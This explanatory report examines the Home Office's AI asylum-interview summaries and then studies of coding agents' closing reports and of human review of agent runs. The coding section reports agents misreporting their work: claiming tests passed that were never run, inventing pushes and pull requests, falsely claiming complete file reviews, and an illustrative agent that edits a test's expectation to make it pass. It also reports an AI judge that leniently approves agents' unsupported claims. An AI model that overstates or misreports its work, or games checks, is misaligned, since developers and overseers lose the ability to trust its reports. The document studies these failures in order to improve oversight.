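Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker could use it. They removed 9% for being inaccurate or missing information, and the Home Office did not publish separate figures for the two faults. The other results, on time saved, caseworkers' confidence and the quality of their decisions, therefore all relate to summaries that had passed a specialist's check, a step that is not part of how the tool works today.

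### Whether the tool changed decisions

The Home Office measured decision quality by having reviewers check a sample of decisions from both groups under its usual quality assurance system. The reviewers upheld a similar proportion in each group and attributed none of the faults they found to the tool. The evaluation does not give the sample size or the two proportions.

Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure* reports that only 52% of asylum decisions met the Home Office's own standards in its internal checks in 2024. If about half the decisions in each group were sound, even checking every logged case would have left a margin of error of about 11 percentage points in the difference between the groups. The pilot could therefore have missed a harmful or beneficial effect large enough to matter across tens of thousands of cases.

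The Home Office's wording also became firmer within the evaluation itself. The evidence supports the statement in the key findings that the tools "did not appear to impact" decision quality during piloting, but not the statement in the conclusion that ACS "did not impact" it.

The Home Office interviewed 11 caseworkers to find out whether they relied too much on the summaries. None thought the summary had influenced their decisions or could influence them, since it did not replace any stage of the process. Their answers are useful evidence of how they worked, but people are poor at noticing this kind of influence. In the school merger experiment, people who had read only half the arguments felt as well informed as those who had read them all. A better test would give caseworkers the same transcript with different summaries and compare their decisions.

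The pilot was also too small to compare outcomes for most groups of claimants. The Home Office found no significant difference between the two groups of caseworkers for the most common nationality and called for further monitoring of the rest. It is unknown whether ACS describes men's and women's accounts differently, as Gemma did with care records. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) argues that a model trained largely on English and Western text may misread interviews with people whose first language is not English. This is plausible, but nobody has published a test of it on asylum transcripts.

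### Checks after the rollout

The Home Office gave ACS to all asylum caseworkers from April 2026. On 20 April, the minister Alex Norris said in a written parliamentary answer (Home Office, *Asylum*, 2026) that the department had not yet rolled it out operationally. When asked about error rates, he repeated the figures from the pilot.

Newer figures came out in the autumn. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries between April and July, and 45 (22%) failed the first review. The specialists then reviewed 56 summaries a second time, and 30 failed. Open Rights Group calculates that 15% of the whole sample was unfit for use at the second stage, and contrasts the 22% and 15% with the pilot's 9%.

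The pilot and the live checks are not straightforward to compare because the specialists applied different tests. In the pilot, they removed summaries that were inaccurate or incomplete. The live checks use a form with five criteria. According to a September reply from the Home Office, quoted by Illingworth, a summary fails if the specialist thinks it does not help a caseworker get to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. The form also scores relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary cannot fail because of a low relevance score.

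A summary could thus omit the man's correction at question 95, lose points for relevance and still pass. The form has the same weakness as faithfulness checks, even though people fill it in by hand. The specialist could fail such a summary for not helping them get to know the case, but the rule doesn't require this. The live failure rate may therefore understate serious omissions. It could also overstate inaccuracy compared with the pilot, since some summaries may have failed only for being unhelpful.

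Open Rights Group also complains that the specialists checked just 0.3% of the summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so this figure assumes one for each of the roughly 70,000 cases the group estimates the department handled in those four months. The percentage checked hardly affects the precision of an estimated failure rate, because a random sample of 203 gives a margin of error of five or six percentage points whether it comes from 7,000 summaries or 70,000. However, the Home Office does not appear to have published how it chose the sample.

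The percentage matters much more for protecting individual claimants. In the pilot, a specialist checked every faulty summary before it could reach a caseworker. If the 15% is typical and the estimate of 70,000 is right, about 10,000 unfit summaries reached caseworkers without that check. Yet Illingworth reports that the inbox where caseworkers can flag problems received seven reports in four months. Some caseworkers may have been too busy to report problems, but others may not have noticed any.

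### The arguments for and against

The Home Office argues that ACS saves time and that caseworkers remain responsible for the decision. At the end of 2024, according to Context, 90,686 cases were waiting for a first decision, and people who wait need publicly funded housing. In another Home Office answer from April 2026, Norris described ACS as an aid that caseworkers cannot use to decide a claim.

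Another argument for the tool is that caseworkers also make mistakes without it. Asylum Information Database cites the National Audit Office, the government's spending watchdog, as finding significant or fail errors in 42% of decisions sampled in the year to May 2025, before the general rollout of ACS. A tired caseworker reading 50 pages can overlook the correction at question 95, and a summary might sometimes catch what the caseworker missed. The relevant comparison is between caseworkers with and without the tool, and the pilot was too small to show which do better.

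High staff turnover is a reason both for and against giving asylum caseworkers summaries. EIN, reporting on an inspection of asylum casework, gives an annual attrition rate of 42.2% and says those who left had typically spent about 11 months in the job. A summary could help a new caseworker understand a case, but someone new is also less likely to know what an interview normally covers and to notice when something is missing. The inspectors also mentioned compressed training and a management focus on productivity, which would make it tempting to read only the summary.

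Ministers maintain that caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth argues that this conflicts with the 23-minute time saving, because that time would otherwise be spent reviewing the transcript, and the tool can save it only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead. The conflict is real but may be smaller than he suggests. Caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, so it may have replaced only a second reading, or helped them read faster because they knew what to expect. The Home Office could have settled this by recording how much of each transcript caseworkers read.

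Reading the whole transcript is also a weaker safeguard than comparing it with the summary. Alsherif and Deen point out that caseworkers do not have to check the summary against the original. A caseworker may read the transcript first, understand it correctly, and then write the decision days later with the summary open.

The critics' other main complaint is that claimants have no part in checking the summaries. An asylum seeker may correct the interview record but does not see the summary, and the Home Office does not tell claimants that it has used AI in their case. The claimant is probably the person best placed to notice that the summary has left out an explanation or a death in the family. According to EIN, a legal opinion written by three barristers for Open Rights Group concluded in March 2026 that parts of the Home Office's use of AI were likely to be unlawful, particularly where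 applicants do not know about it. The opinion is a legal argument, and no court is reported to have endorsed it.

Showing claimants the summary would take time, and some would dispute fair summaries. It would take less time to show it only to those whose claims the caseworker intends to refuse on credibility grounds, because a missing explanation does the most harm in those cases.

There is no sign so far that the tool has sped up the system as a whole. According to Open Rights Group's analysis of official data, reported by EIN, monthly first decisions since April 2026 were about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Saving 23 minutes on a transcript therefore need not shorten the queue, but staffing, new rules or the mix of claims could explain the slowdown, so the data do not show that ACS caused it.

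ACS was still in use in late October 2026. *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) relays that the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing topics for the next year's inspections. The inspector would not confirm which topics were under consideration, but recalled finding the year before that the "effectiveness and reliability" of one of the tools varied. That was probably the policy search tool, the only one of the two in general use at the time. The Home Office said that it regularly monitors the tools and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. In mid-November, *AI is creating a 'digital hostile environment', report warns* (Elton, 2026) was still reporting complaints that the public does not know how the department uses AI.

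Appeals offer some protection against a wrong refusal, but judges may also rely on summaries. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that immigration judges may use a restricted version of Microsoft Copilot to summarise the parties' evidence and build timelines, but not to analyse the evidence. A judge who relied on such a timeline could miss the same correction the caseworker missed.

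### Remembering an event after reading about it

The Home Office intends ACS partly to refamiliarise caseworkers with a case. This seems safer than giving a summary to someone who has never seen the source, because a caseworker who has read the transcript should be able to spot a mistake from memory. But misleading information that people receive after an event can change how they remember it, which psychologists call the misinformation effect.

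Wording can also affect memory without any false statement about what happened. *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024) describes a 1974 experiment in which Loftus and Palmer showed people a film of a car accident and asked them to estimate the speed. The estimates varied with the verb in the question, such as "smashed" or "contacted". The experiment varied a question, not a summary, but reading that a claimant "admitted" something he had only mentioned might similarly change a caseworker's memory of an interview.

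In an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in the Indian newspaper Deccan Herald, people read a story and then either received a misleading AI summary or talked to a misleading chatbot. They formed false memories of the story, retained less of the true information, and were less confident about what they did recall.

In another experiment the newspaper describes, people who received misleading questions from a chatbot formed 1.7 times as many false memories as people who received them in writing. An ACS summary is a fixed text, so it is probably closer to the written questions, but a tool that let caseworkers chat about a transcript could be riskier.

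The misleading summaries were deliberately deceptive, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary AI summaries plant false details, or what an honest but incomplete summary does to memory. An incomplete summary might make people forget the details it omits by strengthening their memory of those it repeats, but this is an open question.

Unlike the people in these experiments, caseworkers know that the details matter, may have taken notes, and can go back to the transcript, all of which should help them. But they also handle many similar cases, which makes it easier to confuse one claimant's dates with another's. The experiments support the limited conclusion that having seen the source does not fully protect a reviewer from an error in a later summary.

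A caseworker would therefore need to check the transcript for every date, name or contradiction on which a refusal depends, even when the interview seems fresh in memory. References to the transcript would make this quick for statements in the summary. But they would not lead a caseworker to the correction at question 95 if the summary left it out, so a caseworker who sees a contradiction would also have to search the rest of the interview for an explanation.

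## Coding agents that report on their own work

Unlike a model that summarises an asylum interview, a coding agent usually summarises its own work. When it finishes a task, it writes a closing message about the files it edited, the tests it ran and the bugs it fixed. The developer who reads this *self-report* has to judge the work it describes. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared such reports with records of the agents' actions in 5,851 real programming sessions. On average, a report referred to about one in eleven of the agent's actions.

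### Three records of each session

The sessions come from SWE-chat, a public collection that developers recorded while working on their own projects. They contain 355,942 tool calls, each of them an action such as opening a file or running a command. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared three records of each session:

- The *stated plan* is what the agent wrote that it would do, either in its messages or in a task list.
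- The *log* lists the tool calls in order. The surrounding software writes it, not the agent.
- The *self-report* is the agent's last message to the user.

A sentence can't be compared directly with a command, so the researchers sorted all three records into six types of action: reading or searching files, writing or editing them, executing commands and tests, fetching material from the network, managing task lists and helper agents, and everything else. They sorted tool calls by name and command. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, split the plans and reports into single steps and claims, which software then sorted by wording.

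The model found plans fairly reliably. In a hand check of 50 passages, 81% of the steps it listed were in the text, and it missed no clearly stated intention in 82% of the passages.

### How much of the work a report mentions

To measure omission, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim in a report to at most one action in the log, and then calculated

$$\text{omission} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of actions that a claim refers to}}{\text{number of actions in the log}}$$

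In an invented case, a website signs its users out too early and a developer asks an agent to fix it. The log has eight actions:

1. Search the project for the time limit.
2. Open the login file.
3. Edit the login file.
4. Run the tests; one fails.
5. Open the failing test.
6. Change the result that this test expects.
7. Run the tests again; all pass.
8. Save the changes to the version history.

The report reads: "I corrected the time limit in the login file, and all tests pass." Its two claims match actions 3 and 7, so omission is 1 − 2/8, or 0.75. A reviewer would most want to know about action 6, because the agent may have got the test to pass by changing what the test requires. But the study's formula counts every action the report leaves out equally, whether or not it bears on the reviewer's decision. If the report had also mentioned the search and the opening of the login file, omission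 would have fallen to 0.5, but the reviewer would have learned nothing useful.

Across the 5,115 sessions with both a log and a report, mean omission was 0.906. Much of this is unavoidable, because a report that covered every action would be as long as the log. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. The matching rule raises the score further because it counts each claim for only one action, even a claim like "I updated all twelve files". With four claims and 59 actions, omission can't fall below 1 − 4/59, or about 0.93.

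The study also raised the score by comparing only the last message with the actions of the whole session. A session can contain several requests, and the agent may well have reported after each of them, so the developer had probably learned more along the way than a reader would infer from the 0.906.

The omission rate was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, although according to the paper's abstract, omission did not depend on whether the session later needed human correction. The difference is statistically significant but far too small for omission to be a useful sign that a particular piece of work is faulty.

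Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested how well Claude Haiku 4.5 could reconstruct the log from the report alone. They asked it to list the types of action the report implied, then scored the list against the log. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and falls for both missing and wrong actions. The mean was 0.202, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the agent's actions. Length also limits this score. Against a log of 59 actions, a list of four correct entries and no others scores 0.13, and a list of seven scores 0.21. A report can therefore score low and still include everything important to the developer.

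Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, came closer to measuring what a reviewer needs. They had agents repair known faults in open-source software, and used a model to write 4,799 questions about what happened in 37 of these tasks, including failures, decisions and remaining risks. A model answered 52.0% of the questions correctly when given all of the agent's reports up to that point, and 92.7% when given the full record.

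The gap also appeared when the agent's work succeeded. In 30 of the tasks, hidden tests confirmed that the agent had fixed the fault. At the end of these tasks, after the agent had been explicitly told to assess the remaining risks, the model scored 57.1% from the reports and 91.9% from the full record. In one task on Django, a widely used framework for building websites, the agent had discovered that some users who changed their password could get a server error on their other devices. Its reports did not convey this, although a reviewer deciding whether to accept the repair would surely want to know.

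Two people examined a sample of the lost information. They judged that the report mentioned the matter too briefly to answer the question in 55 to 59% of cases and did not mention it at all in another 34 to 42%. When a model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, the share of correct answers rose by about eight points. So some of the loss comes from how agents use the space they have, though most of the gap probably can't be closed without longer reports. Models wrote, answered and graded the questions, so human reviewers might do better or worse. When a second model repeated the whole procedure from the same records, the gap was almost the same (39.8 points against 40.7).

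### Reports that resemble the plan

Agents often depart from their plans, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether the reports then follow the plan or the log. They first measured how far each agent had departed:

$$\text{divergence} = 1 - \frac{LCS(P, L)}{|P|}$$

Here $P$ is the sequence of action types in the plan, $|P|$ is its length, and $L$ is the sequence in the log. $LCS$ is the length of the longest series of action types that appears in both sequences in the same order, even if other actions come in between. Divergence is 0 when the log contains the whole plan in order and 1 when it contains none of the plan's action types.

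They then calculated a *repair index*, which compares the report's sequence, $R$, with the other two:

$$\text{repair index} = \frac{LCS(R, P) - LCS(R, L)}{|R|}$$

A positive repair index means the report resembles the plan more than the log. For example, an agent plans to edit a file and then run the tests. It reads two files and edits one, but never runs the tests, so divergence is 0.5. If it reports that it edited the file and ran the tests, both steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the repair index is (2 − 1)/2, or 0.5. A report that mentioned only the edit would score 0.

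The repair index is positive when an agent's report resembles its plan more than its log. In the 2,327 sessions with a plan, log and report, the median index was exactly zero and 38.7% of sessions had a positive index, so reports in general did not resemble the plan more than the log. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan relative to the log, with a correlation of 0.548. The median index was negative where the agent had followed its plan completely, and it rose with divergence until it became positive. Adjusting for the lengths of the three records made almost no difference.

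But some of this correlation follows from the formulas. If the log contains the entire plan in order, everything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the repair index can't be positive. Each planned step missing from the log raises the index's maximum possible value. Some correlation would therefore be likely even if agents ignored their plans when writing reports. Pairing each plan and log with a report from a different session would show how much of the 0.548 correlation comes from the formulas.

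Even without this problem, a correlation would not show that agents intend to hide anything. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge this, and suggest that training may favour coherent stories or that models may use the plan as an outline when they summarise.

A high repair index also doesn't show that a report is false. An agent might plan to update some settings files by hand, then run a script instead because it is faster. If it reports "I updated the settings files", the wording would probably count as writing, which matches the plan, but the log would contain only the execution of a script. The report would get the highest possible repair index even though it is true.

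Departing from the plan did not appear to be a fault in itself either. Agents skipped 27.7% of their planned steps on average, but developers were no more likely to change code from agents that strayed further from their plans.

### Claims with no action behind them

Individual claims give better evidence of false reporting. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked some of them against the logs by hand. In these examples, a *push* uploads changes to a shared copy of the project, and a *pull request* (PR) asks the project's owners to accept them.

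| Claim in the report | What the log contains | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Reading files and searching the test files for text, but no command that runs tests | No |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | Reading, three edits and a check of what had changed, but no push | No |
| "Created PR #117." | Looking up the results of an automated build, but no command that creates a pull request | No |
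| "Committed merge resolution." | A merge, three edits, a saved version and a push | Yes |

Other reports gave totals, such as 62 new tests, that nothing in the log could confirm. The first claim in the table may be true, since the tests might have passed if the agent had run them. But the agent did not run them, and a developer who reads "All tests pass." will assume that it did.

A test run in the log does not always show that the agent tested the final version of its code. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a report in which GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, said that the final version of a program worked correctly on two test cases, but the final file differed from every version the agent had run.

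Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. It found 16,118 episodes, and two experts confirmed 93% of a sample of 200. In 22.58% of the episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success too early. That figure is a share of these episodes, not of all sessions.

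In one episode, a developer asked an agent to check item by item that a task was complete and that the feature worked. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place. The developer then tried the feature and got an error, because the database lacked a column that the new code needed.

Misreporting made up a growing share of the episodes between February 2025 and April 2026. But complaints of all kinds became rarer over the same period, so misreporting may not have become more frequent. Some of the growth may also come from a shift towards command-line agents, where misreporting accounted for 27% of episodes, compared with 20% for agents built into a code editor. Within each group, the increase was not statistically significant.

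Counting complaints misses every false claim that the developer believed, and these do the most harm to a review. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) instead checked 435 reports from SWE-chat against the session records, whether or not anyone had objected. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%), and 100 of those reports contained two or more.

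Yang and colleagues examined 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated what its work achieved. One agent merged two sets of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong place, so the pull request it was meant to update had not changed. The agent had taken all of these actions, and a reviewer who checked only whether the tests had passed would have found nothing wrong. Users needed another 4.3 messages on average to sort out a challenged claim.

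### A lenient AI judge

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich originally planned to measure how many claims were unsupported across the whole collection. Simple rules could match a claim to the log if the claim named a file or a command. For the rest, a little over half of all claims, an AI judge compared each claim with the actions that might support it and decided whether any did.

To test the judge, they drew 99 of the claims it had handled and coded them by hand without seeing its verdicts:

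| | Judge: supported | Judge: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Human: supported | 29 | 7 |
| Human: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The judge found 67% of the claims supported, and the human coder found 36% supported. They agreed on 56% of the claims, and Cohen's kappa was 0.185, not far above chance. The judge accepted 37 claims that the human rejected and rejected 7 that the human accepted, so most of the disagreements favoured the agent. The sample excluded the claims that were easy to match and included set numbers from each of the judge's verdict categories, so the 36% is not a rate for agents' claims in general.

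The human coding may have been strict in places. In an earlier round that allowed "partly supported" as an answer, 77% of the judgements were "partly supported", so many of these claims were hard to classify. A forced choice between yes and no turns small differences in standards into opposite answers. But that alone would not explain why the disagreements were five to one in the agent's favour.

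The researchers published the failure and drew no conclusions from the judge's overall finding that 35.3% of claims had no support. They kept the omission score because, they reasoned, a lenient judge finds too many matches and so can only understate omission.

An organisation that uses one AI to check another's reports would be relying on the step that failed here. The judge caught 26 of the 63 claims that the human found unsupported, or 41%. More than half of the 66 claims it approved had no support in the log, according to the human. A lenient judge like this mostly gives reviewers a reason not to check the log, whereas one that erred equally in both directions would at least raise false alarms that sent them to it. The judge's mistakes also add to the agent's own, because an agent that overstates its success needs a strict check.

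The judge and most of the agents apparently came from the same model family. The paper names only Claude Haiku 4.5 for its own measurements, and Tang and colleagues report that Claude models produced about 95% of the labelled responses in SWE-chat. Models may rate work from their own family too highly. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) tested four AI judges on the handling of customer complaints, and all four favoured answers from their own family, though GPT-5 did so much less than the others. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich planned a comparison with a model from outside the family but did not run it, so it is unclear how much of the leniency comes from a shared family.

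It is unlikely to be the only cause. Yang and colleagues gave the reports and session records to GPT-6 Astra, a far stronger model from a different company, and asked whether it could find any unfaithful claims. It found 60% of the ones the researchers had identified. When they told the same model what to check, such as whether a test result belonged to the final version or whether a search had covered every case, it found 87% and raised fewer false alarms. The instructions came from their study of claims that agents had admitted were wrong. The 87% may be somewhat too high, because Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels could share the model's errors. Even so, giving a judge a list of specific things to verify seems much safer than asking it a general question.

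### Other agents and other tasks

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study is a single preprint about coding. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accounts for 82.9% of the sessions, and all of them come from developers who chose to record their work in public projects. The studies by Tang and by Yang can't independently confirm its findings, because Yang and colleagues used the same collection of sessions and Tang and colleagues took more than a quarter of their sessions from it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also looked for records of agents doing other kinds of work, but one of the two collections they considered contained no text by the agents, and they did not process the other in time.

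*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) found misleading reports from other companies' models as well as from Claude. In this controlled experiment, the researchers asked twelve recent models from seven companies to review sets of 100 to 519 files and report how they had done it. A file counted as read if even one line unique to it had reached the model. In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not disclose the gap. The combined rate of false claims and undisclosed gaps ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna.

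Agents that wrongly claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. An AI judge classified the reports in this study too, but it had less room for leniency because software had already identified which files the agent had not read.

Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the experiment demanding. They used large collections of files, partly because smaller ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the rates they found do not apply to all agent work.

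Results are more reassuring on smaller jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent set-ups small programming tasks that each offered a tempting shortcut. In 12 attempts each, most set-ups never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and two did so twice. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents, two of which made tool calls that could be read automatically. Those two ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps, although the study confirmed 13 exaggerated claims overall.

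The difference may lie in how much work an honest report requires. An agent can run a set of tests with one command, but reading 519 documents takes many steps, and the agent can claim to have read them in one sentence. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish a job, which would matter most when the job is tedious. They did not test this explanation, but it gives reviewers a reason to check the logs of long, repetitive tasks first.

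## People checking agent runs: summaries, full traces and linked evidence

A reviewer who doubts an agent's closing message can check the record of the run. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find mistakes in these records and whether a better display helps. They ran three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent from Microsoft Research that works mainly in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, who all worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents.

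### Errors missed in a long list of steps

As Magentic-UI runs, it displays a *trace* made up of its plan, a description of each action, and a short summary of each group of actions, with browser screenshots alongside. The agent writes most of the text, so the trace isn't strictly a log.

In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once. It had to add a pizza to an online shopping cart, list all the tuna appetisers on a recipe website, and calculate what a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Participants could correct the plan, take over the browser or start again. Even so, 16 of the 31 completed attempts gave a wrong result: one of nine pizza orders, five of ten recipe lists and ten of twelve aquarium calculations.

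The mistakes were small but changed the outcome. The participant with the wrong pizza order had added garlic puffs and fries. According to the agent's text, the cart held three items. The participant believed this, but the cart in the browser held only two. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those participants noticed, but none worked out the correct figure.

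Participants found the trace wordy and repetitive, and hard to pick up again after looking away. Many focused on the final result and opened the trace only if something looked wrong. One saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

### Three shorter displays

In the second study, participants reviewed finished runs and judged whether each answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. The researchers made three shorter displays by hand and kept the original trace available. The *Flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order. The *Citation* display justified the answer in a short text with phrases linked to screenshots. The *Specification* display listed the requirements for a correct answer and the agent's assumptions, also with links to screenshots.

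| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so the Specification display may have had easier ones. The ranking is therefore tentative, but participants' comments suggest why the Flowchart did worst. A flowchart makes a sensible plan easy to see but hides mistakes in carrying it out, and people who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable.

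With the Specification display, several participants felt cut off from what the agent had done, and they returned to the original trace more often than with the other displays. This extra reading may partly explain the Specification display's better score. Participants ranked the original trace last for overall preference, but the eight who also ranked the displays for checking an answer put it first. They apparently valued the full detail but did not enjoy working through it.

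### Faster and more confident, but no more accurate

For the third study, the researchers combined these ideas in one display. It kept the trace and added a list of assumptions and a checklist of requirements, each marked as met, unknown or contradicted. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to highlighted passages and screenshots. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished runs, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong. Participants rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 7.

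| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when approving a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when approving a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The published averages also imply that participants rejected 13 of the 24 wrong answers they judged with each display. Accuracy therefore rose only because they rejected two right answers with the original display and none with the new one.

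The change in confidence is more worrying. With the original display, people were 1.4 points less sure when they approved a wrong answer than when they approved a right one. A team could have used that difference, for example by sending low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the new display the difference disappeared, so a second review of those approvals would have caught almost no additional errors.

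The study was too small to settle either point. The 95% confidence interval for the time saved includes the possibility of no effect, and the interval for the rise in confidence about wrong answers only just excludes it. Still, there is no sign that the new display helped people catch more errors.

### Why confidence and accuracy came apart

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the checklist's green ticks contributed to the higher confidence. They filled in the checklist from the agent's own reasoning, so a requirement that the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a tick. This was realistic, since a working product wouldn't have access to the correct answers.

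Participants also tended to check the parts that had a clear answer. They redid the arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text, and missed an error elsewhere. One said he was trusting the agent to have searched completely, but added, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong". Each successful check gives a reviewer a reason to feel more confident, even if the error is in an unrelated part.

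Unstated assumptions are especially hard to catch this way. The aquarium charges residents of Washington State a different price, but visitors have to tick a box to get it. The agent consistently left the box unticked, assuming that the family lived elsewhere. For a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page, the agent consistently assumed that the family lived in the state. In the first study, only two of the 12 participants noticed the assumption about the aquarium. Checking the listed price and the multiplication would not have revealed it, because both were correct.

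The new display listed such assumptions, and participants found this useful. But a reviewer still has to decide whether an assumption matters, and three participants disagreed with some of the agent's assumptions. Two worried that a short list meant the display had left something out.

Participants' standards of correctness also changed as they worked. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and considered that "probably good enough". The three people who noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day wanted to use different calculations, such as the average price or the weekend price. Others changed their request after seeing what the agent had found. A confident reviewer may therefore apply a different standard from the researchers', and some apparent mistakes in the first study may have been reasonable choices. This explanation applies less to the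 third study, which used questions with fixed answers.

Participants in the third study could also use the browser freely, and many did the task themselves. That could have made their accuracy more similar across the two displays. It also suggests that everyday reviewers would catch fewer errors than these participants did, because repeating the work defeats the purpose of delegating it.

### How people review agents at work

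Outside experiments, people rarely read a whole run. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 researchers how they reviewed their agents' output. Thirteen skimmed it and prioritized what looked important, 12 asked the agent follow-up questions, and only two read it from beginning to end. Seven said their agents produced too much to review completely.

Software practitioners describe similar habits in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Several interviewees skipped the agent's displayed reasoning, or gave up on reading it, because it was too long. Still, 69.2% of survey respondents reported interrupting, redirecting or stopping agents when necessary. How closely practitioners watched an agent depended on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time available. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on hour-long interviews with developers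 in the summer of 2025, also treats such shortcuts as a normal part of the job. It describes the kinds of oversight developers carry out and the rules of thumb they use to get around the difficulties of oversight.

Skimming works if reviewers can tell which parts need a closer look. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Samaradivakara and colleagues tested this with 36 people overseeing a coding agent whose work contained silent defects, which cause no visible failure. Participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same for every task, although they found the defects far more often in some tasks than in others.

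The study therefore distinguishes how well people think they are overseeing an agent, what they do to oversee it, and whether they catch the problem. An employer would learn little about whether a reviewer caught the problem by counting the tests the reviewer ran or asking how sure the reviewer was.

Even a check of the final numbers can miss a defect, as a case from a computational biology laboratory shows. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork with a team that tests agents on ordinary laboratory tasks. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used a single fly to represent all of them.

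That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the agent's results fell within the permitted margin and the team initially counted the run as a success. They discovered the problem only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its numbers. With a less typical fly, the same procedure would have given a wrong result.

Reviewing the procedure takes much longer than checking a number. Passi and Singh cite a run in which five cooperating agents worked out the westernmost and easternmost American cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper, to produce an answer of two place names.

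Researchers in a separate set of 12 interviews by Suh and colleagues had also found errors late or by luck. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 cases instead of 2,000. Another confirmed that the agent had followed the plan but later found a mistake in its code that affected the result. A third caught a single faulty condition that invalidated an entire experiment, but only because an expert could tell the result was suspicious.

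Mistakes can also occur long before their effects appear. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined 95 failed runs by six multi-agent systems. The typical error occurred about 18% of the way through a run, and the failure typically became visible after another two thirds of the run. A reviewer who starts at the end and reads back a few steps would see the failure but probably not its cause.

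In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the agent's mistaken belief before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. Claude annotated the runs, so these figures depend on its judgement. Comparing its labels with human ones is only a partial check, because the human annotators had marked the decisive mistake, which may not be the earliest. The study also did not test whether people would have noticed the contradictions.

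### Linking statements to recorded steps

If each statement in a summary links to the step that supports it, a reviewer can check any statement they doubt without reading the whole record. The Citation display worked roughly this way, though the researchers made its links by hand.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, propose a way to prepare the evidence automatically. Their method, called the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, arranges the record of a run as follows:

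1. Software divides the record into small units, such as a paragraph of the agent's text or a command together with its result. Each unit keeps its original wording, its place in the record and an identifier.
2. The software groups units that belong to the same activity into a demand, the actions taken and the response.
3. It then groups these activities by task and keeps them in their original order. The latest task is labelled as current and the earlier ones as history.

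These stages follow fixed rules and use no language model, so they cannot invent a step or soften its wording. A language model then reads the arranged record and lists decisions the user should check, with the identifiers of the supporting units. The user can follow each identifier to the original text.

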